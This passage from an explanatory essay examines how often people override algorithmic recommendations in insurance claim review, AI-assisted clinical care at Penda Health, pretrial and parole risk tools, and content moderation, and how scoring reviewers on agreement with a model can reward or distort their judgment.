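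The system made financial sense. Processing a denial normally could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had been paying many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Officials estimated this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Having a doctor read each file could have cost more than that. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the system's development, argued that the system targeted unnecessary or potentially harmful care, and that everyone gains when spending on such care falls.

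But a list can't reflect what a patient's own doctor has noticed. Nick van Terheyden had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer sided with him seven months after the test.

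Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Debbie Day, a former medical director there, later alleged that the speed of reviews helped determine raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna said it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors' work. If Day is right, Cigna had no need to score doctors on agreement with PXDX, because a doctor who took the time to open a file would fall behind.

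### Appeals against insurance denials

Patients can appeal denials, but the results are not a reliable estimate of how many denials were wrong. The best national figures are for Medicare Advantage, where insurers often require approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

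Newer figures are lower. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that insurers' decisions improved, because it covers only standard, non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrollment.

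In the 2024 data, patients and doctors appealed roughly 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 of those appeals, or about 80%. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. If every reversal corrected an error, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

People who appeal are probably more likely to have a strong case, since a doctor who thinks a denial is fair has little reason to fight it. This would make the reversal rate higher among appeals than among denials in general. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. Cigna expected people to appeal only 5% of PXDX denials, and former employees said many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than appeal.

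A denial can be reversed on appeal even if the reviewer made no mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, so the denial could have been reasonable at the time. Reversal rates also vary by insurer. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser 51%. Centene's first decisions may have been worse, or it may have been more generous on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer, which gives it a reason to reverse doubtful denials first. Medicaid insurers, which don't face this automatic check, reversed 47% of appealed denials in 2025.

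The figures also combine denials that involved an algorithm with denials that didn't, so they can't show how well reviewers catch a model's errors. They leave out requests that insurers approved but should have refused. To estimate the error rate, an insurer or regulator would need to have independent doctors review a random sample of all decisions, including approvals and denials that weren't appealed.

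### Encouraging agreement at Penda Health

Clinics in Kenya provide the strongest evidence that encouraging people to follow a model can help. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics, mostly in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship treat most patients. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home "on any other day." A warning from the clinic's AI tool led her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

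The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each finding, diagnosis or treatment after the clinician enters it and moves to the next field. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still choose whether to change the decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access to the tool. The software ran silently for the others, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. Penda mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any topic was still red. This is close to an override rate for the most serious alerts,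 although a clinician could also leave a visit in red by not reading the alert.

In the first month, clinicians left about 35–40% of visits in red, and those with the tool did so almost as often as those without it. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and began to encourage clinicians to act on them. Managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues'. Respected colleagues gave weekly coaching, and Penda publicly recognized people who used the tool well. This was a mild form of agreement scoring, though Korom and colleagues mention no fixed target or penalty. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

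To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the encouragement began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The treatment reduction amounts to one fewer visit with an error for every 14 visits. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance.

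The encouragement may not explain all of the improvement after the first month. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during that month, and the clinicians gained practice. The comparison between clinicians with and without the tool is strong evidence for the whole package, but the study did not randomly assign the rankings and coaching. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

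Clinicians seem to have done more than click to clear the red alerts. They spent a median of 16.4 minutes with each patient, compared with 13.0 in the other group. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians were writing better notes before they saw any advice. They may have learned medicine from the tool, or learned how to write notes that avoided a red response.

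The physicians who rated the visits had only the notes, and research in Nigeria suggests that ratings made from notes can differ from those made after examining the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan, read feedback from a language model and revised the plan. An on-site doctor then examined the same patient independently and rated both versions. These doctors saw little or no improvement. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written records. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, while the on-site doctors' ratings of the same plans showed no significant change. The academic physicians may have been better judges, or the on-site doctors may have known things about the patients that weren't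 in the notes.

The Nigerian health workers were free to ignore the model, but they were poor at choosing when to do so. They followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the on-site doctor's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Following every recommendation would have more than doubled the net number of changes toward the doctor's plan, from about 0.3 to 0.7 per patient, but it would have moved the workers' choices of laboratory tests further from the doctors'. Pressure to agree with this model might have improved the workers' advice to patients while adding unnecessary tests. These counts give minor and vital changes equal weight.

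A later trial at Penda tested nearly the same tool without extra incentives to follow it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool, but the difference could still have been due to chance. The earlier study also found no significant difference in how patients said they felt.

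Experts in this trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This strongly supports the view that people left to themselves often reject good advice. It is still unknown whether coaching and rankings would have helped the patients, because the two Penda studies measured different outcomes and neither compared the same tool with and without encouragement.

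Several features of Penda's approach probably made it safer than naviHealth's target. Clinicians recorded their own view before seeing the tool's feedback, and they could keep it after reading the alert. Penda checked the quality of the alerts before it pressed clinicians to follow them, and independent physicians then checked whether the clinicians' decisions had improved. NaviHealth could not cite a comparable study.

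But the left-in-red rate still counted justified disagreements as failures. One clinician complained that the tool gave a red alert for injected medicine even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep anything down. Raters found no treatment error in 32% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was red, and found an error in 34% of visits where it was green. To get a perfect score, a clinician would have had to give up some good decisions, and would have got no help with the errors the tool missed. Penda could keep the coaching and reduce this problem if its quality team read a sample of the visits left in red and stopped counting the justified ones against the clinician.

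## Override rates in pretrial and other criminal-justice risk tools

Judges also often override risk tools, but their overrides are harder to check than those at Penda's clinics, where physicians could reread the notes. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. Economists have found a way around this problem, and their results are the best evidence for limiting overrides. In one American city, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

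### From a risk score to a recommendation

A pretrial risk tool usually predicts whether a defendant, if released before trial, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, bases its scores on the defendant's age and criminal history.

Someone has to decide how much risk justifies jail before a risk score can lead to a recommendation, so two courts can make different recommendations from the same scores. In Virginia, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, adds up points and converts the total into a risk level. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes how a chart called the Praxis then combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. A judge may override the recommendation because they doubt the prediction, or because they would accept more or less risk than the officials who set the cutoff. The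 override rate counts both kinds of disagreement together.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, found that the median judge in Kentucky granted release without money bail to only 37% of the low- and moderate-risk defendants for whom the state's 2011 law recommended it, an override rate of 63%. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did.

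The override rate is much lower if only decisions that keep the defendant in jail count as overrides. Many defendants can pay their bail, and 67% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released after the reform, so by this measure judges overrode about a third of the recommendations. A judge who sets bail they expect the defendant to afford still overrides the tool under this measure if the defendant can't raise the money.

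If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level. Release without bail rose more, by 13 points, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. The larger increase probably comes partly from people who would otherwise have paid bail to be released. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways." They may have learned from cases that went badly or just returned to old habits, and either would raise the override rate.

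These figures are compatible with Albright's finding that the recommendations made Kentucky judges more lenient. Recommendations can change many decisions even if judges reject most of the advice.

Virginia also uses a tool in sentencing. It identifies low-risk people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses and recommends them for probation or a shorter jail term instead of the sentence in the state's guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median judge gave such a sentence to about 40% of the people the tool recommended. The strictest judges did so for about 20%, and the most lenient for almost 70%. After the state adopted the tool, the share of eligible offenders who got such a sentence went from 34% to 33%. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan also found that judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment and, in a survey, disagreed about its value in sentencing.

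This variation is an argument for pressing judges to agree with the tool, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Two people with similar records should not get different sentences because they came before different judges. A shared recommendation can reduce that inconsistency only if judges follow it.

Judges also respond to whoever controls their careers. Stevenson and Doleac argue that elections give Kentucky's judges a strong reason to avoid looking soft on crime. In New Jersey, the governor appoints judges, and both governors in the years Stevenson and Doleac discuss supported criminal justice reform. The state's jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool, but the reform changed many other things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much appointment mattered.

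### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Courts can observe missed hearings and new arrests only among the defendants judges release, so they cannot count how many jailed defendants would have missed a hearing or been arrested again. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision selects which cases get an outcome.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would also have released 80 people, but only 70 of them are the same, and 8 of those 70 missed court or were arrested again. The judge jailed the other 10 people the algorithm would have released, so the algorithm's total could be anything from 8, if none of the 10 would have missed court or been arrested again, to 18, if all of them would have. The judge's total of 12 could be better or worse than the algorithm's.

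Comparing outcomes only among released defendants can make the algorithm look safer than it is. Judges may have jailed some low-scoring defendants for good reasons that the algorithm couldn't take into account, such as a threat against a witness, and the comparison leaves those defendants out.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem by using differences between judges. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court's schedule determined which judge took a case, so defendants arrested at about the same time were assigned to strict or lenient judges more or less at random.

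The method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants whose risk scores are low enough for the algorithm to release them at a given cutoff. For each judge, calculate what share of these defendants the judge released and how many of the released got into trouble.
2. Plot the judges on a graph and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. Since the judges had similar defendants, this estimates how often trouble would have occurred if everyone below the cutoff had gone free.
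3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the cutoff where both release the same share of people.

The last step separates skill from leniency. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks them in the same order, gets the same result as the algorithm, so only a judge who ranks people differently can do better or worse.

### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

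The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends jail for anyone who scores 6 on new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and some form of release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the jail recommendations, or 18% overall. Angelova and colleagues used the narrower definition of an override, counting people who paid bail as released. The broader definition, used for Kentucky's median judge, would give a higher rate because the tool never recommends money bail, and judges had set it for 37% of the people who were released.

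Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate, while 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% and 10% shares in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

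The comparison with random choice is the most surprising result and the least certain. About 15.9% of the defendants judges released got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. Because judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they jailed would have got into trouble. Another extrapolation puts the rate for all defendants at 13.5%, which implies a rate below 2% for those jailed. That seems too low for a group judges considered dangerous or unreliable.

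The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the best case for judges beyond it, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Results were similar when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

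The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm amount to about six people, and the margin of error includes zero. But skill seemed to persist, since among the 54 judges with enough cases, those who did well compared with the algorithm in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

These judges had little chance to learn anything beyond the tool's inputs. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders said little. A judge who hears a full argument about a defendant might have better reasons to override, so the 90% figure may not apply to other courts.

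### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between a judge's override rate and their skill, so ranking these judges by how often they agreed with the algorithm would not have identified the better ones. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict skill either, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

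Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the other judges. Both groups overrode the tool at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants with similar records, but they differed in how they used information that was in the report but not in the score. The weaker judges were less likely than the others to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much about risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, even though that charge did predict higher risk.

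The weaker judges also reacted more to unrelated news. After a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Most of the extra detentions were of people the algorithm recommended releasing, and they did not noticeably reduce misconduct among those who were still released.

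In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to set money bail, and less to demographic factors such as race. They were also less likely to set money bail and more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or supervision.

This may mean that the better judges did more than predict better. If treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, some judges may have got better results by helping the people they released. A limit on overrides wouldn't necessarily prevent this, as long as judges could still choose the conditions of release.

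### The randomized trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a less favorable picture of one tool, the Public Safety Assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the assessment and its recommendation. The judge then either required cash bail or accepted a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without depositing money.

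The trial also included a form of blind review, because the software calculated a recommendation even when the judge didn't see it. The judge's decision differed from these hidden recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened without the tool.

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested after release, or gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again. They dealt with the missing outcomes by relying on the random assignment, which should make the share of defendants who would not be arrested if released the same with and without the tool. If the judge gives signature bonds to two more of these people per 100 cases when the tool is available, the judge must also require cash bail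 from two fewer of them. Researchers can count the people who got a signature bond and were not arrested, so they can calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing which individuals it affected.

They compared three ways of making the decision:

- **The judge with the tool** did not make significantly fewer errors than the judge without it.
- **The judge without the tool** required unnecessary cash bail less often than the tool would have.
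- **The tool alone** was generally harsher. It never actually made the decisions, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate. They found no clear difference from the judge in how often it would have released people who then had a new arrest.

Whether the judge or the tool is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The data clearly favored the judge only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one new arrest after release. If a new arrest is worse than unnecessary bail, the trial gives no clear answer. The data did not clearly favor the tool at any weighting Ben-Michael and colleagues tested.

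They also asked Llama 3, an older open language model, to make the same decisions from the tool's inputs. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's, too.

The two studies used different tools and courts and asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cutoff to match how many people each judge released, while Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the cutoff officials had chosen. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still make worse decisions because its cutoff is too strict. Scoring judges on agreement presses them to follow the cutoff as well as the ranking, so a court should check both first.

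### What a uniform limit would do

The mid-Atlantic results strongly support limiting overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker group of judges raised the misconduct rate by 3.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the better group lowered it by 1.5 points. The average increase of 2.4 points implies that the better group handled roughly a fifth of the cases. This group is larger than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm because it also includes judges whose results were uncertain.

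If the court had stopped all judges from overriding the algorithm's choices while keeping each judge's release rate, the misconduct rate would have fallen by 2.4 points. If it had stopped only the weaker judges, the rate would have fallen by about 2.7 points. A uniform ban would therefore have achieved almost nine-tenths of the possible improvement, falling about 0.3 points short because it also blocked the better judges' overrides.

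The court would struggle to identify its better judges in order to exempt them. Although the judges averaged about 600 cases each, Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are too imprecise to judge most individuals reliably. Override rates wouldn't help, because the better judges and the others had similar ones. A 15% cap would force both groups to give up about the same share of their overrides. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching all judges what the better ones seem to do, and adding to the algorithm the information the better ones use.

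Research on other professions has mostly found similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode more often made worse hires. They also cite a 2021 study of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that most departures from medical guidelines were not justified by measurable differences between patients. But a 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than others to follow guidelines about their own medicines, perhaps because they knew more.

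### What accuracy leaves out

A bail decision involves more than predicting misconduct, even where the law limits what a judge can consider. In the mid-Atlantic city, people whom judges released against a jail recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those released on the tool's advice. Combined with the paper's other figures, this implies a misconduct rate of about 29%. The tool correctly rated these people as riskier, but strictly enforcing its recommendations would have jailed all of them, including the roughly 7 in 10 who went to court and had no new arrest.

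Angelova and colleagues compare judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so they don't have to decide how many people to jail, but a court that limits overrides does. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because they depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. Both the algorithm and the test of its accuracy use arrests, so the test could miss errors that come from policing.

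By law, judges in this city may consider only whether a defendant will miss court or have a new arrest, and officials tell them so explicitly. Virginia's sentencing judges can consider several purposes, so a judge who rejects a recommendation for probation may agree that the person is unlikely to reoffend but think the crime deserves jail. Checking whether the person later reoffends can't show whether that decision was right.

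Catalonia's prisons show why the choice of accuracy measure matters. Their RisCanvi tool helps officials decide on parole by estimating an inmate's risk of reoffending from 43 factors, including education, history of violence, and mental health or addiction problems. The prison service first intended it for groups such as murderers and sex offenders, then extended it to the general prison population. Euronews (2024), citing an audit by the organization Eticas, reports that the tool directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022.

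Government sources told the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi has a success rate of 75% to 80%. The Catalan justice department also said that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found the tool's predictions robust and comparable to those of similar tools abroad. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites an official report from 2014 in which 77% of the people who reoffended had been rated medium or high risk (the tool's sensitivity) and 57% of those who didn't reoffend had been rated low risk (its specificity).

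Suppose 30 of every 100 inmates would reoffend. At those rates, RisCanvi would flag about 23 of them (77%), along with 30 of the 70 who would not reoffend, so most of its warnings would be wrong. An official who overrode none of the warnings would keep many people in prison who could have been released safely, and one who overrode them at random would release many who would reoffend.

Professionals may also value a tool without wanting it to make the decision. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found that people's predictions became more accurate with algorithmic support, though not all the gains were statistically significant. Participants who used the tool in their jobs said they didn't foresee a fully automated system, but they considered the tool useful for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases.

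### Virginia's 15% ceiling

Virginia directly limits overrides by the pretrial officers who prepare recommendations for judges. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of the risk tool's recommendations, with a written justification for each formal override. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around the pretrial system, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions.

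One officer thought that nobody should ever override the tool. Another, in a neighboring jurisdiction, overrode it so often that the state questioned him, though it never penalized him. He understood that the state reviewed his compliance rate "from time to time."

Officers can easily get around the ceiling. They can leave the recommendation unchanged and write a note to the judge about a defendant's circumstances, which doesn't count as an override. They can also change the inputs. One officer described to Riley how, when a defendant was close to the cutoff, the officer would revisit answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation would change. The officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate. Riley doesn't say that the ceiling caused this, but a ceiling makes it more tempting, and the log would record the result as agreement. If officers adjust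 the inputs often, the state also loses the accurate records it needs to test the tool.

Officers sometimes enter different inputs because they interpret a question differently, not because they want to change the score. Virginia's tool asks whether a defendant has a job. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, including people paid informally, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. Two defendants in the same situation could therefore get different scores without either officer overriding the tool.

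Officers sometimes overrode the tool for reasons other than doubts about its accuracy. One refused to recommend release for people accused of sexual offenses against children, "based just on the optics of the charge," although these defendants often had no criminal record. Another, who said "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," recommended against release in rape cases so that the pretrial office would not be blamed for a later crime.

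This weakens the case for a cap, which does little harm to accuracy only if reviewers save their overrides for the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. If they save them for the cases most likely to get them into trouble, they may give up the more useful overrides first. Virginia could check this by looking at what happened to the people officers wanted to detain but judges released.

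Other officers had goals that the tool doesn't account for. One thought that a homeless person who used heroin every day would be safer in jail than outside, where they might die of an overdose. The tool predicts missed hearings and new arrests, so its score can't show whether she was right. Whether she should be allowed to jail someone for their own safety is a legal question that a 15% limit doesn't settle.

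Kentucky has taken more control over the inputs. State-run call centers calculate the scores, and the state's tool doesn't require an interview. But pretrial officers also write reports on a defendant's finances, past conduct and history of drug or alcohol abuse. Riley found that these reports give officers considerable room to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. The court's data would then show the override as the judge's.

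## Content moderators and data labellers whose answers also train and grade the model

When Virginia's pretrial officers adjust a defendant's answers, the state loses some of the records it needs to test its risk tool. Social media companies test their models against moderators' decisions and also use those decisions to train the next version. If a moderator accepts one of the model's errors, the company may count it as a correct answer when it grades the model, and the next version may learn to repeat it.

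### How a moderation queue produces an accuracy score

A platform uses a model called a classifier to estimate how likely each post is to break a rule. The platform removes some posts automatically and sends others to human moderators. A moderator, who often sees the classifier's suggested label, decides whether the post stays up and which rule, if any, it breaks. An auditor later re-checks a sample of these decisions. The moderator's accuracy score is the share of sampled decisions that the auditor agrees with.

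According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company's software picks posts for human review based on their severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Reviewers mark the policy each post violates, and Meta uses those labels to train the software. It also audits random samples of decisions by both the algorithm and the reviewers.

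Platforms scored moderators on agreement with auditors long before they used today's AI. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), the journalist Casey Newton described Facebook moderators in Phoenix who worked for the contractor Cognizant. Each week a quality auditor re-checked 50 or 60 of a moderator's decisions, and Facebook staff re-checked some of the auditor's. The target score was 95%. A moderator who removed the right post but named the wrong rule lost the point.

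A sample of 60 is too small to measure accuracy well. A moderator who is right 95% of the time would miss the target in about 35% of weeks, while one who is right 90% of the time would meet it in about 14%.

TikTok moderators in London described a similar system in 2025. For *Unveiling*, a report supported by a trade union, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former workers there. They had to score above 90% while reviewing 172 videos an hour, or one every 21 seconds. Disputed decisions went to quality analysts. A former moderator whom Gebrekidan calls Julius said that three scores in a row below 90% could put someone on a performance improvement plan, which he saw as a way of letting people go.

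Scores also affected pay. Julius said a colleague who did just 0.2% better than you might get a bonus when you didn't. If two moderators are each right about 95% of the time, detecting a real difference of 0.2 percentage points between them would take roughly 95,000 audited decisions each. Unless TikTok's audits were enormous, many of those bonuses were due to chance.

Newton and Gebrekidan both describe people checking moderators' work. Neither reports a company scoring moderators against the classifier, but an auditor who also sees the classifier's label may follow it.

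### What different answer keys reward

A company has to choose whose decision counts as correct, and each choice rewards something different.

| Answer key | What earns a high score | Errors that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Senior auditor | Deciding as the auditor would | The auditor's own, including classifier errors the auditor accepts |
| Majority of colleagues | Deciding as most moderators would | Errors most moderators share, such as missing a slur in a dialect few of them speak |
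| Policy team | Applying the rule as its writers read it | Harm the rule doesn't cover |
| The model itself | Accepting the classifier's label | All of the classifier's errors |

The most direct form of agreement scoring uses the model's output as the answer key. Answer keys based on auditors' or colleagues' decisions can also contain the model's errors, because those people may have seen its suggestions.

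In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a careful reviewer who corrected 30 of a model's 50 errors and introduced 19 reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95% for a careless one who accepted everything. An auditor who is always right would score two such moderators at those same percentages. If the auditor instead sees the classifier's labels and accepts half of its errors, the careful moderator's score falls to 95.6%, because the auditor marks 15 good corrections as mistakes and 10 missed errors as correct. The careless moderator's score rises to 97.5%.

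In this example, the careless moderator scores higher than the careful one once the auditor accepts more than about 18% of the classifier's errors. The company would then be rewarding agreement with the model without having decided to. The penalty for the careful moderator would be smaller if the auditor and the careful moderator miss the same errors.

A majority vote doesn't remove the model's influence if everyone sees the same suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. When workers saw no suggestions, the majorities chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had assigned. When workers saw GPT-4's labels, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on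 the display format. If the majorities kept the labels they would have chosen anyway, they also accepted roughly 70–80% of the GPT-4 labels they would otherwise have left out.

The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose also rose, from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. A company that treated consensus as a sign of quality would have thought the labels had improved.

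Laziness doesn't seem to explain this. Workers with suggestions spent longer on each quotation, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions, and they did no worse on questions testing their understanding of the task. The task was subjective, so some of GPT-4's labels may have been reasonable choices that people hadn't considered. But when five people have seen the same suggestion, their opinions aren't independent.

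A policy team is better placed to judge what a rule means because it writes the rule. It can also settle cases where good moderators disagree. Its time is limited, though, so most scores will still depend on auditors or colleagues. The classifier's label can influence a policy team too, if the team sees it.

### AI suggestions in the moderator's queue

Thirteen moderators told Bloomberg about working with AI suggestions, in a report The Star published as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025). All but one said the tools made their jobs harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who worked for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the suggestions failed to match about 80% of the time and "we don't even look at them." A moderator of TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, whom the report calls Kevin, put the failure rate at up to 70%. For example, the software had circled a young child's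 face and given the age as 17.

These are estimates by the moderators, who may remember the failures best. If the estimates are even roughly right, these moderators weren't showing automation bias, and scoring them on agreement with the software would have been a serious mistake. TikTok said its use of AI to support moderation was at a very early stage and that new tools had to meet firm quality benchmarks.

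Kevin took the time to correct the software, which added to his workload, but not everyone will. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online participants AI suggestions for carbon emission figures in company reports. Some had to supply the correct figure when they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

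For a moderator with 21 seconds per video, even a short correction form is a substantial cost.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than people who viewed it favorably. A company that dismisses moderators for disagreeing with its software risks losing some of the people who are best at checking it.

Platforms have since moved much of this work to newer AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June. In November, Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reported that TikTok was also cutting moderators. The moderators' complaints from 2025 may not apply to the newer systems.

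Meta says its newer moderation systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). If so, a typical reviewer who often overrode the systems would probably make decisions worse. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Both accounts could be true, because a system can be better on average and much worse in some languages.

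In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the system. It seems to treat those reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, which is sensible as long as they decide without seeing the system's answer.

Little public evidence shows how platforms score the moderators who now check AI decisions. The Bloomberg interviews describe the suggestions but not how managers treated corrections, while Gebrekidan's describe the scores but not whether auditors saw the classifier's label. Contractors do compete on quality scores. On its *Social Media* page, for example, TaskUs advertises a 93% "moderation quality score" for a client. This competition gives contractors a reason to discourage decisions that an auditor might mark wrong, including good corrections of the AI.

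### Error rates in the EU's transparency reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to publish how they moderate content. Meta's report for the first half of 2025 covers 23.8 million posts and other items that Facebook removed in the EU, about 81% of them automatically. Users contested 2.25 million removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, or 35% of the number contested.

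As with insurance denials, this doesn't show the error rate for all decisions, because most people never appeal. The restoration rate also varied by rule, with Facebook restoring 55% of contested nudity removals and 12% of contested hateful conduct removals. Software had made about 94% of the nudity removals and about half of the hateful conduct removals, so automation may have made more mistakes on nudity. People may also be more likely to appeal weak cases over hateful conduct than over nudity.

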